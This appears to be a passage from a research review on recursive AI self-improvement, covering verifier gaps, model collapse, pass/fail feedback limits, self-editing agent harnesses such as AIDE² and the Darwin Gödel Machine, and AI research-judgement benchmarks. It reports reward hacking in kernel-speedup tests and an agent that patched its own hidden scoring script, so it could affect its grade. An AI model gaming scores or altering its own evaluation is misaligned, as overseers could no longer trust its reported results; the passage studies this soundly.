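Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models from 2023 and 2024. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of asking them to judge answers. In larger models, the gap was larger relative to the room left for improvement, at least with the more stable ways of asking. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. Checking a proof can be easier than finding it, but a model that doesn't know a fact has nothing to check its answer against.

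On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from filtering, even though checking a finished grid is easy in principle. Filtering raised the accuracy of one model with 72 billion weights from about 9% to 26%, while smaller models of the same family gained nothing. Judging requires some skill of its own, and the smaller models may not have had enough practice at it.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in large models as in small ones. Pass@k for large $k$ also fell. Song and colleagues suggest this happened because the models could not recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. Without a new source of information, the loop cannot improve the model past this plateau. A stronger verifier generally widened the gap, though, so outside help can raise the limit.

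The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues gives an idea of how widespread this dependence is. It ranks the signals that guide self-improvement by reliability:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers
2. Results of running code, such as tests
3. Learned judges, such as another language model
4. The model's own confidence or consistency

Across the papers, self-improvement tended to be stronger where the signal ranked higher. The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and 74% of the papers date from 2026, so few have had time to attract scrutiny. The survey also notes that almost every new system that revises its own output now relies on an external signal, such as a test result or a document search, and papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

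In the Mirror Loop study, one of the experiments in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over those rounds. A single outside check in the third round led the models to add new information again. Other work in the survey shows that, without such a check, rewarding a model based on its own confidence strengthens the mistakes it is most confident about.

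But a model can sometimes improve without outside signals. In a system called Self-Verified Distillation, a model filtered its own solutions to questions with no answer key, and it improved at mathematics, science and coding. This is the result we would expect from a positive gap. How far such gains can go is still unknown.

Introspection could help more with this limit than with sharpening, but mainly through monitoring. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models' activations track whether an attempt is on course to succeed. A model that could read this signal reliably might judge its attempts better and so widen the gap. A separate program could also read the activations, in which case the model would not need to introspect. The ability to change its activations on purpose would not by itself show the model which answers are right. On trivia, introspection might reveal that the model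 is guessing, but it could not supply the missing fact.

A system can also discover, without looking inward, that its standard of success is misleading. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran four rounds of training on a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks, with no person involved. At one point its internal test scores reached record highs while an external score had stopped changing. The system needed only these two sets of scores to detect the mismatch and begin counting a high internal score as evidence against a candidate.

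### Does training on model-written text ruin a model?

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of what they first learned and then degenerate. This decline, called model collapse, is the best-known reason to think a self-training loop must fail.

Finite samples alone can make a model lose information when it is retrained on its own outputs. Suppose that one in every thousand documents in a model's training data mentions a certain plant. The model learns this frequency perfectly and then generates 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the plant is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A successor trained only on those documents would have no information about the plant, and no later generation could recover that information. Rare things therefore keep disappearing, and common ones take their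 place.

The simplest remedy is to keep the old data. In the example, the plant stays in the training set as long as the original documents do, no matter how many the model adds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) credits Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) with showing that adding model-written text to the existing data can lead to a very different outcome than replacing that data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable.

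Accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from getting better at generalising. The model would plateau rather than decline, but a plateau is still a problem for a loop that is supposed to keep improving.

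Another remedy is to filter the text. In the loops that improved models at mathematics and Go, a checker or the rules of the game determined what counted as success, so the models did not train on their outputs indiscriminately. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a perfect verifier could stabilise repeated training. It also finds that selection within a small, isolated pool of data removes the variety the loop needs. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines whether, for a simple statistical model, verification can make the model's own samples useful without more real data.

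A verifier that checks only correctness does not preserve variety in a model's outputs. If a model knows five sound ways to prove a theorem and gradually stops using four of them, a proof checker will still pass every attempt. Training can also become unstable for reasons unrelated to the verifier. Chen and colleagues cite coding experiments in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward depended on a reliable automatic check.

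Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be fully closed. A self-improving model therefore needs some outside information to avoid collapse, but nobody has established how much. An archive of human writing or a proof checker may be enough, and neither requires a person to take part in each round.

Better introspective control would do little to prevent the loss of rare knowledge when models are retrained on their own outputs. A rare plant, for example, disappears when a finite sample happens to miss it, and the original model's control over its activations doesn't affect that. The next model can't detect the gap because it never learned about the plant. A model with a good overview of its own knowledge might slow the loss by deliberately writing about rare subjects, but keeping the old training data is easier and more exact.

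### How much can a model learn from pass or fail?

A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and get back a single verdict, pass or fail. Information theory puts a limit on how much such a verdict can convey. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

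| Success rate | Most information per attempt, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

At a 1% success rate, a pass conveys about 6.6 bits of information, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure conveys only about 0.015 bits because it was almost certain.

Suppose a training algorithm must find which of 1,000 equally likely approaches works best on some kind of problem. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, which requires at least 10 attempts at a 50% success rate and more than 120 at 1%. Real algorithms need many more. With 16 attempts per problem and a 1% success rate, all of them fail 85% of the time, leaving GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

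Learning from rare successes is therefore possible, but it takes many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's roughly five million attempts yielded less than a megabyte of right-or-wrong information. That was enough for a large gain in its mathematics score because the model already had most of the skills and needed to learn when to use them. This also helps explain why sharpening is easier than learning something new, since specifying an unfamiliar approach may take far more bits than the few needed to choose between existing ones.

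This limit slows improvement but stops it only if the success rate is zero. Developers can speed up learning by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. *Scaling Up RL*, for example, left out problems that the model always or never solved. As a model improves, suitable problems become too easy, so the loop needs a steady supply of harder ones. Systems such as R-Zero can provide them by writing their own problems.

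Richer feedback also helps. For programming problems, *Scaling Up RL* scored each attempt by the fraction of tests it passed. With ten tests there are eleven possible scores, which could convey up to 3.5 bits, and an attempt that passes nine tests no longer gets the same score as one that passes none. An error message can also indicate where the program failed.

Other methods give feedback on every step. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that scoring the individual steps of a solution works better than scoring only the final answer, partly because a wrong argument can end in a right answer. Scoring steps by hand is expensive, but on-policy self-distillation avoids it by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra information, such as a reference solution, while the student has to solve the problem without it. Training then moves the student's choice of each token towards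 the one the teacher would have made.

Richer feedback is not necessarily more accurate. A page of comments from a language model conveys much more than a pass from a good test suite, but it may be wrong, while the little that the pass conveys is mostly about whether the program works. A teacher given the solution also tends to write more briefly and directly, and Chen and colleagues report cases where the student mainly learned this style.

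Introspection could ease this limit by helping a model work out which step caused a failure. If a 40-step proof fails, the verdict doesn't show which step was wrong. An outside program can find out by restarting the attempt from different steps and counting how often each restart succeeds, but this takes many more attempts. A model that could locate the faulty step itself would avoid many of those attempts. To do so, it would mostly need to monitor its reasoning, much of which is in the text, and would have little need to set its activations at will. But the model would still be judging its own work, so training on its diagnoses would help only if it found real mistakes more often than it blamed sound steps.

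## Can an agent improve its own code without insight into its own thinking?

Since 2025, several groups have built software-writing agents that can edit their own harness and test the result. Some of these agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to make the edits. None of them looks at its model's activations, so their results are a fairly direct test of how far self-improvement can go without introspection.

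### Studying oneself from the outside

An agent that reads its own code and logs gets third-person knowledge of itself, which anyone else could get in the same way. A man who learns from a recording that he snores has the same kind of knowledge. Suppose the agent keeps failing at long tasks, and it finds in the logs that every prompt contains the full history of earlier attempts and that the failures begin when the prompt gets too long for the model. The agent can replace the history with a summary, run the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keep whichever scores better. An engineer would do much the same with someone else's program, so the agent doesn't need to notice what happens inside the model as it processes an overlong prompt.

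Reading the code shows how a change works, but it does not establish what the changed agent can do. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) treats an agent as a fixed model plus a scaffold, or harness, and the agent's abilities also depend on how the model reacts to the changed scaffold. For example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require a proof that the tool helps, whereas current systems test the tool instead of relying on proof or insight.

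### The two loops of AIDE²

In September 2026, the company Weco AI published one of the most thorough experiments of this kind. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a score to improve. It edits the program, runs it, sees a public score and tries again. It stops when it has spent a fixed sum of money on the model's tokens and on running the programs. The agent then picks one of its solutions to submit.

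In the outer loop, another agent looks at the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best version so far. To grade a version, the system scores the solution the version submits for each task on hidden data and averages the scores. The new version replaces the current best if its grade is higher.

The hidden scores penalise a research agent that fits its solutions too closely to the data it can see. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public scores, so the hidden scores affected which versions were kept. The fixed budget prevents a version from winning just by using more resources.

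The three kinds of task were training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Every version of the research agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model. The outer loop used Claude Opus 4.7, a more expensive model that was affordable there because proposing a rewrite costs much less than grading it. Opus ran inside Weco's own production agent, which the company's staff had developed over two years and which also served as the baseline for comparison.

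AIDE² started from a deliberately simple research agent and ran for 8 days without human involvement. It accepted 7 of the 99 rewrites it proposed, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent got 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further complete runs also produced improvements but accepted only two and four rewrites.

### What the accepted rewrites changed

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent, from step 85, chooses among five strategies, such as making cautious edits or rewriting the program aggressively. It chooses using a standard formula that favours successful strategies but also gives neglected ones a chance. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues working on it with a different strategy.

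The starting agent also put its whole history into most prompts. The final agent used a short summary instead, and added up to three recent error messages if at least 15% of its attempts so far had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark, so the same money could buy more attempts.

An engineer could find these problems by reading logs, and fixing them did not require fully understanding the agent. One accepted change was a rule meant to avoid picking a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent picked. Selection accepts or rejects a whole version, so a useless part can survive alongside useful ones. Srikanth and colleagues say that the final agent is hard to interpret and that they don't know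 which of its parts matter.

Another accepted change, a patch included in the final agent, stopped one task's hidden scoring script from crashing on every test case when a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation and did not exploit it. But the patch shows that the agent could affect its own grade through its code, and it may have raised the score on that task without improving the solution. Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence of improvement than the grade.

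### Did the gains carry over to other tasks?

The researchers tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in selection. A higher score is better on all of them.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
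| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both discovered agents clearly beat the starting agent. The step-85 agent was also well ahead of the human-built agent on the contest puzzles, but its lead on MLE-Bench was small, and its lead on FML-Bench was much smaller than the margin of error. The selection tasks included nothing like the weather forecasting task, yet both discovered agents made the same family of changes to the forecasting program in all three attempts. The human-built agent found a comparable solution at most once. Between steps 47 and 85, performance clearly improved only on the contest puzzles.

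The final harness also helped other models. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on the contest puzzles in the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did not measurably improve with the final harness.

The researchers also measured reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips, and the agents could see how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then used the kernels to train a real model. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel looked more than 2% faster on its own but crashed or lost more than half of that speedup in training.

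The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. AIDE² never selected for a lower rate. There were only 38 cases, so the count fell from 21 to 12, and the final agent had three fewer than the human-built one. The measure also counts kernels that fail in real use for innocent reasons. One plausible cause is that the final agent, whenever it asks for code, adds a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. But the researchers did not test which rewrite was responsible.

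### Can the improved agent take over as improver?

AIDE² never changed the weights of its two models, and in the 8-day run the human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites. Liu, Feng and colleagues call a process recursive only when its gains also improve the improver, so by their definition the run was ordinary optimisation. It was unusual, though, because it optimised a research agent, and a better research agent might also be better at rewriting research agents.

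Srikanth and colleagues tested this possibility in the ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in charge for another three. All six runs started with the step-47 agent as the one to improve. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The average got close to its final level after about 20 steps with the step-47 agent in charge, compared with about 40 with the human-built one. If that difference is real, the step-47 agent improves agents considerably faster. But the runs varied too much for three of each to show whether it is, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

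Both averages and the final grade of the 8-day run are close to 0.78, which may be about as high as Gemini 3 Flash can get on these tasks with this budget. If so, final grades could not show which agent was better at making improvements, but a harder set of tasks might.

### An archive of worse versions

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, the same coding agent solves programming problems and edits its own code. This design assumes that a better programmer will also be better at editing itself. The first version of the agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A separate model analyzed the parent's failures and suggested an improvement, and the parent made the change in a copy of its own code.

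AIDE² always edits its best version. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps every version that can still edit code, including poor ones, and chooses a parent at random with a probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of problems the version solves and $n$ is the number of its working offspring. The formula favours versions that solve more problems and versions that have fewer working offspring. For example, a version that solves 20% of problems and has no working offspring is about as likely to become a parent as one that solves 50% and has nine.

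On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best version's score rose from 20% to 50%. It had gained finer editing tools and a habit of making several attempts and picking the best. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
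| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting score on Polyglot, a second set of programming problems, was 14%. Without the archive, a bad edit became the basis for everything that followed. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a system that only accepts improvements would have discarded both.

The third row is the most relevant to recursion. When the first agent made every edit, the score improved early and then levelled off. The full system's new versions were also more likely to still be able to edit code (about 51%, compared with about 33% when the first agent made the edits). So the agent making the edits seems to have improved, at least at programming.

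Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have gone beyond 50%. One run took about two weeks, and the best proprietary agents of the time still scored higher. The gains also carried over unevenly to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used. The harness discovered on SWE-bench raised the model's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%, while the harness discovered on Polyglot raised its Polyglot score by only about one point.

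A version that solves many problems may still produce poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, therefore guides its search by how productive a version's whole line of descendants is.

### Taking a better improver into a new field

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its own code but not its instructions for diagnosing failures, which people had written for programming tasks. *Hyperagents* tested the system on two other tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Its typical score was zero on both. After people rewrote the instructions for each task, it did much better.

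The hyperagents could rewrite the improvement procedure themselves, and they matched or slightly beat the version that people had adapted. To test whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements, the researchers froze the improvement procedures that had evolved on papers and robots and applied them to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, agents produced by the original procedure typically scored 0, while those produced by the evolved procedures scored 0.63. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 0.62, while transferring only the evolved task-solving code gave 0.10.

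This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can improve its ability to improve, but the comparison with a score of zero exaggerates the effect. The starting agent scored 0 because it did not write its grades in the required format, so the original procedure had failed to fix a fairly simple problem. When the researchers let the procedure keep changing for 200 rounds, agents that began with an evolved procedure reached 0.64 and agents that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved procedure seems to have sped up progress without clearly raising the final score.

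The hyperagents improved partly by keeping better records of themselves. They wrote code that tracked the scores of successive versions, and they stored notes for later versions to use, including two that an outside engineer could have written from the same files. In one, they compared version 55, which was accurate but rejected too many papers, with version 64, which was slightly less accurate but better balanced, and recommended combining their strengths. In the other, they recorded that a later change had overcorrected, so that the agent accepted 94% of papers.

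Zhang and colleagues kept the models, tasks and evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed how parent agents were chosen. They say their results do not yet show that the improvement can accelerate itself or continue without limit.

### A robot agent that rewrites its method

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, November 2026) tested more formally whether a system can improve its own method of improvement. In the experiment, a language model controlled a simulated robot arm in tasks such as sorting cubes or building a tower. The model's weights stayed frozen, and the system could change only part of its prompt. That part consisted of general rules, which could not contain numbers, and facts about the robot, which had to cite a measurement. A proposer, also a language model, rewrote both after studying failed attempts. The system kept a rewrite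 only if it led to at least three more successes on a separate set of tasks without increasing the number of unsafe episodes.

The model could respond at most 14 times per task. With the starting text, it succeeded in 42 of 99 episodes on kinds of task the system never practised. In five runs with the later versions of the procedure, it succeeded in between 18 and 42 more episodes with the improved texts. Most of the gain came from the first or second accepted rewrite, and progress then levelled off.

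The model had mainly learned to do more with each response. In one tower-building episode, it had used 13 responses to make 25 calls to the robot, such as commands to move the arm or close the gripper. With an improved text, it needed 6 responses for 27 calls. The lesson suited this model, and when Yang and Xu gave one of the improved texts to a different model, that model's successes fell from 21 to 13.

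A simpler system that kept every rewrite without testing it improved for two generations and then got worse, ending with only 24 successes. Its rules had begun to refer to particular training tasks and include numbers from particular scenes. In the third generation, its results were still rising on the training tasks but halved on new ones.

The researchers then let the system rewrite the proposer's instructions for learning from failures. In the first attempt, the system filled them with tips for operating this robot, such as how high to hover, and none of the rewrites beat the original. Yang and Xu then added a rule that the instructions must make sense for any robot. In the second attempt, one rewrite clearly beat the original, with 112 successes out of 144 compared with the original's 83. But the original had scored 117 in the first attempt, so its lower score in the second may just have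 been bad luck.

The new instructions did better in a fresh comparison with three runs for each set. All three of their runs produced an improved text, compared with one of three for the original instructions, and they had 229 successes to 166 on one set of unfamiliar tasks. But runs with the same instructions varied a lot, and if the instructions made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so that figure could not have fallen below 5% even if every run with the new instructions had beaten every run with the original ones. Yang and Xu conclude that the system improved its method once, by an amount they could not establish.

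The improved texts also created a danger. The gripper touched the table in seven episodes on unfamiliar tasks, and all seven involved an improved text. The rear of one finger sits 12 millimetres below the gripper's tip, but the robot's tools report only the tip's position. This was harder to fix because the rules required a measurement for every fact, and no tool measured the finger. An agent's third-person knowledge of itself is limited by the instruments it has.

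### Why do these loops level off?

A fixed test can stop such a loop. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-editing agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything the test can distinguish, and it reports a method designed to overcome this limit. The robot agent had a similar problem, because once it used its responses efficiently, a better method of improvement could add little.

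The frozen model may also limit how much an agent can improve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh, 2026) reports that 30 agents from one model family tended to fail on the same tasks. On 23 of 55 tasks, most of the agents failed, so a majority vote would not have helped. Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh argue that an agent gains less and less from revising its work if it always has the same changes to choose from. They suggest that new tools or a new way of dividing up tasks could add to its choices even if the model never changes. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it.

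Some apparent improvements may come from the extra computation that the search uses. An agent that tests a hundred versions of its harness on a benchmark makes many attempts at the problems, and it might have done just as well by using that computation to work on the problems directly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with similar budgets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, evolving the harness did no better than simple ways of using more computation on each problem, and the evolved harnesses did not carry over well to new tasks. But harness evolution beat a simple search by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. The fixed budget in AIDE² covers each research agent's own work but not the computation used to find a better agent. That extra computation is worthwhile if people then use the improved agent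 on many other tasks, so the results on other benchmarks matter a lot.

### Is the improver the same system?

"Self-improvement" suggests that one system does both the improving and the getting better. In practice, developers often divide the work between models:

| System | Who proposes changes | Who runs the changed agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | o1 diagnoses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
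| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o1 diagnoses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edits | o3-mini |
| Robot agent, most runs | DeepSeek-V4-pro | DeepSeek-flash |
| Robot agent, rewriting its method | DeepSeek-flash | DeepSeek-flash |

In AIDE², Claude improves the harness that Gemini runs in. This counts as self-improvement only if the "self" includes both loops. AIDE² is therefore a weaker example of a machine improving itself, but better evidence about introspection, because Claude cannot introspect on Gemini. Whatever Claude knew about how Gemini would behave in a new harness came from outside Gemini.

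A stronger proposer does not seem necessary. In one run of the robot experiment, DeepSeek-flash proposed changes to its own text and gained 35 successes, about as many as when the stronger DeepSeek-V4-pro proposed the changes. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), a single frozen model likewise uses the harness and rewrites it. A model may have some private sense of which instructions will work on it. The robot experiment shows no sign that this gives a large advantage, but a modest one could have been hidden by the other proposer's greater capability.

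### What can knowledge from outside replace?

Agents have improved their own harnesses by studying them from the outside, without introspection. They have found faults in their search, memory and tools by reading code and logs, and used tests to learn which repairs worked. In *Hyperagents*, agents also used this kind of knowledge to improve the procedure that makes the changes.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (September 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish that this improvement reliably speeds up from round to round. Lack of introspection may be one reason, but fixed tests, frozen models and the cost of repeating experiments would hold back even an agent with perfect insight. Introspection also would not have revealed the low finger on the robot's gripper,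 because the model had never received any information about it.

An agent's weights are harder to improve than its code, because the agent can learn very little about what to change by reading them. *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview by the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which models edited their own weights directly. A model with 27 billion weights improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7% to 70%. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves. The overview presents these results as experimental evidence, still far from showing that models have a general ability to train themselves.

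Introspection could matter most for faults that don't show up in code, logs or scores. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued for an option it disliked, its activations contained an objection that did not appear in its answer. An agent that reads only its own transcripts would miss the objection, although a separate program that reads the activations could find it. The agents in these experiments had neither introspection nor such a program, so nobody yet knows how much faster they would have improved with either.

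## Does AI research need judgement that models lack?

AIDE² and the other agents that rewrote their own harnesses were trying to raise a score that people had chosen for them. Researchers often have no such score, and have to choose a question, decide how long to persist with an approach that isn't working, and judge what their results prove. The claim that self-improvement needs deliberate control is most plausible for this kind of work. Selection can tune a system over thousands of attempts, but a research project may allow only a few, so the researcher has to notice a bad plan and drop it while the work is under way, which is a form of online steering that happens over days rather than sentences.

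### Sticking with the first plan

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined how often agents change plans. They analysed 1,338 runs of a benchmark in which an agent gets a small language model, a test, and ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score. They separated the agent's strategy (the training method, data source and order of training stages) from its execution (everything else, such as the learning rate and data format).

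The agents carried out the training well and improved the model on all seven tests, but each tended to use the same strategy whatever the test. Claude Code usually began by training all the model's weights on example answers, while Codex CLI usually trained a small add-on instead. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, only 74 (2.1%) differed in strategy. The researchers often couldn't tell where the training data came from, so they may have missed some changes. Where they could tell, the source changed in only 2.7% of pairs.

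They then gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a journal, a library of training advice and an evaluator that reviewed its work on request. The agent had closed 49% of the gap between the untrained model and its official trained version, and with this help it closed 75%. In three of these runs, one for each test, it adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On a programming test, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reviews. The agent noted in its journal that training on examples had reached a plateau, and it wrote scripts for reinforcement learning. But it never ran them, and it trained on examples 14 times.

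The evaluator was also Opus 4.6, configured the same way as the agent it advised. So the model, at least as the evaluator, could tell that the plan had stalled and name an alternative, which is monitoring without control. The warning was in a text file, so the agent could read it without inspecting its own activations.

Lim and colleagues got the agent to switch strategies by restarting three finished runs from a point partway through and telling it to use a particular alternative. With the same time left as in the original runs, it scored 65.2% on school mathematics, up from 47.8%, and 62.8% on programming, up from 52.0%. On the AIME, it solved two of 30 problems instead of none. When the researchers only asked it to reconsider its strategy, it kept the same one every time and did no better than before.

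In the programming run, the agent ignored the evaluator's advice to use reinforcement learning but followed the same instruction from a person. The person's instruction gave the agent little new information. Models are trained to follow users' instructions, and the agent may have treated the evaluator's advice as optional, although the experiment did not test this.

Three restarts are also a small sample, and the researchers chose the restart points and the alternatives after seeing how the original runs had gone. The restarts show that a better plan was available, but not that switching usually helps. In the benchmark runs, some switches helped and others did harm. Nobody has measured how often human researchers would change strategy in the same ten hours.

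### Giving up too early

Agents can also abandon a plan too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as conference reviewers would. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a table of data has drifted from the kind of data a model was built to handle. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for graphics processors.

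The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines without help. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the impenetrable prose.

The authors did like the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches. But the agents dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been looking for could not exist.

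After that, neither agent started over. A reviewing model read their drafts across fifteen rounds in total and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the points the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

These agents changed course too readily at first and too reluctantly later. Poor judgement about evidence would explain both failures, because the agents first treated a weak test as decisive and then treated repeated rejections as requests for edits. An inability to change course would explain only the second.

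These results warrant caution because the study covers only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Some members of the core team had already said publicly that they doubted runaway self-improvement was near. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness and saw most of the same failures, although this agent overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. The coauthors disagree about the underlying cause of these failures, and their suggestions include a lack of creativity and a tendency to stick to early beliefs.

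The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

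Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over an existing baseline on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by building on a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments, although the method works. This resembles the early quitting that Kirgis and colleagues saw.

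SDPO is a hard standard to meet because it is a published success, and most research ideas fail. No human team tried to invent a method under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show how the agents compare with a typical researcher.

### Choosing experiments more efficiently than experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with people under the same conditions. They split the work between two roles so that coding skill would not affect the result. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A "Coder", always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts, and each allowed 40 hours on one processor.

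The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. A model's efficiency relative to this baseline is its compute multiplier:

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the processor time needed to reach a score $s$, and $s$ is the final score of the worse run. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2.

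Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the best human attempts, but how much more is uncertain. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Final scores rose much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, efficiency grows 16-fold in a year, but final scores grow only about 1.8-fold. Models are therefore improving much faster at reaching a good result quickly than at surpassing it.

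A Researcher would waste processor time if it stuck with a failing plan or dropped a good idea too soon. So the results are evidence that a current model can make good decisions about experiments, even though models have little control over their activations. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance, and they looked for ones with quick feedback and easily checked results.

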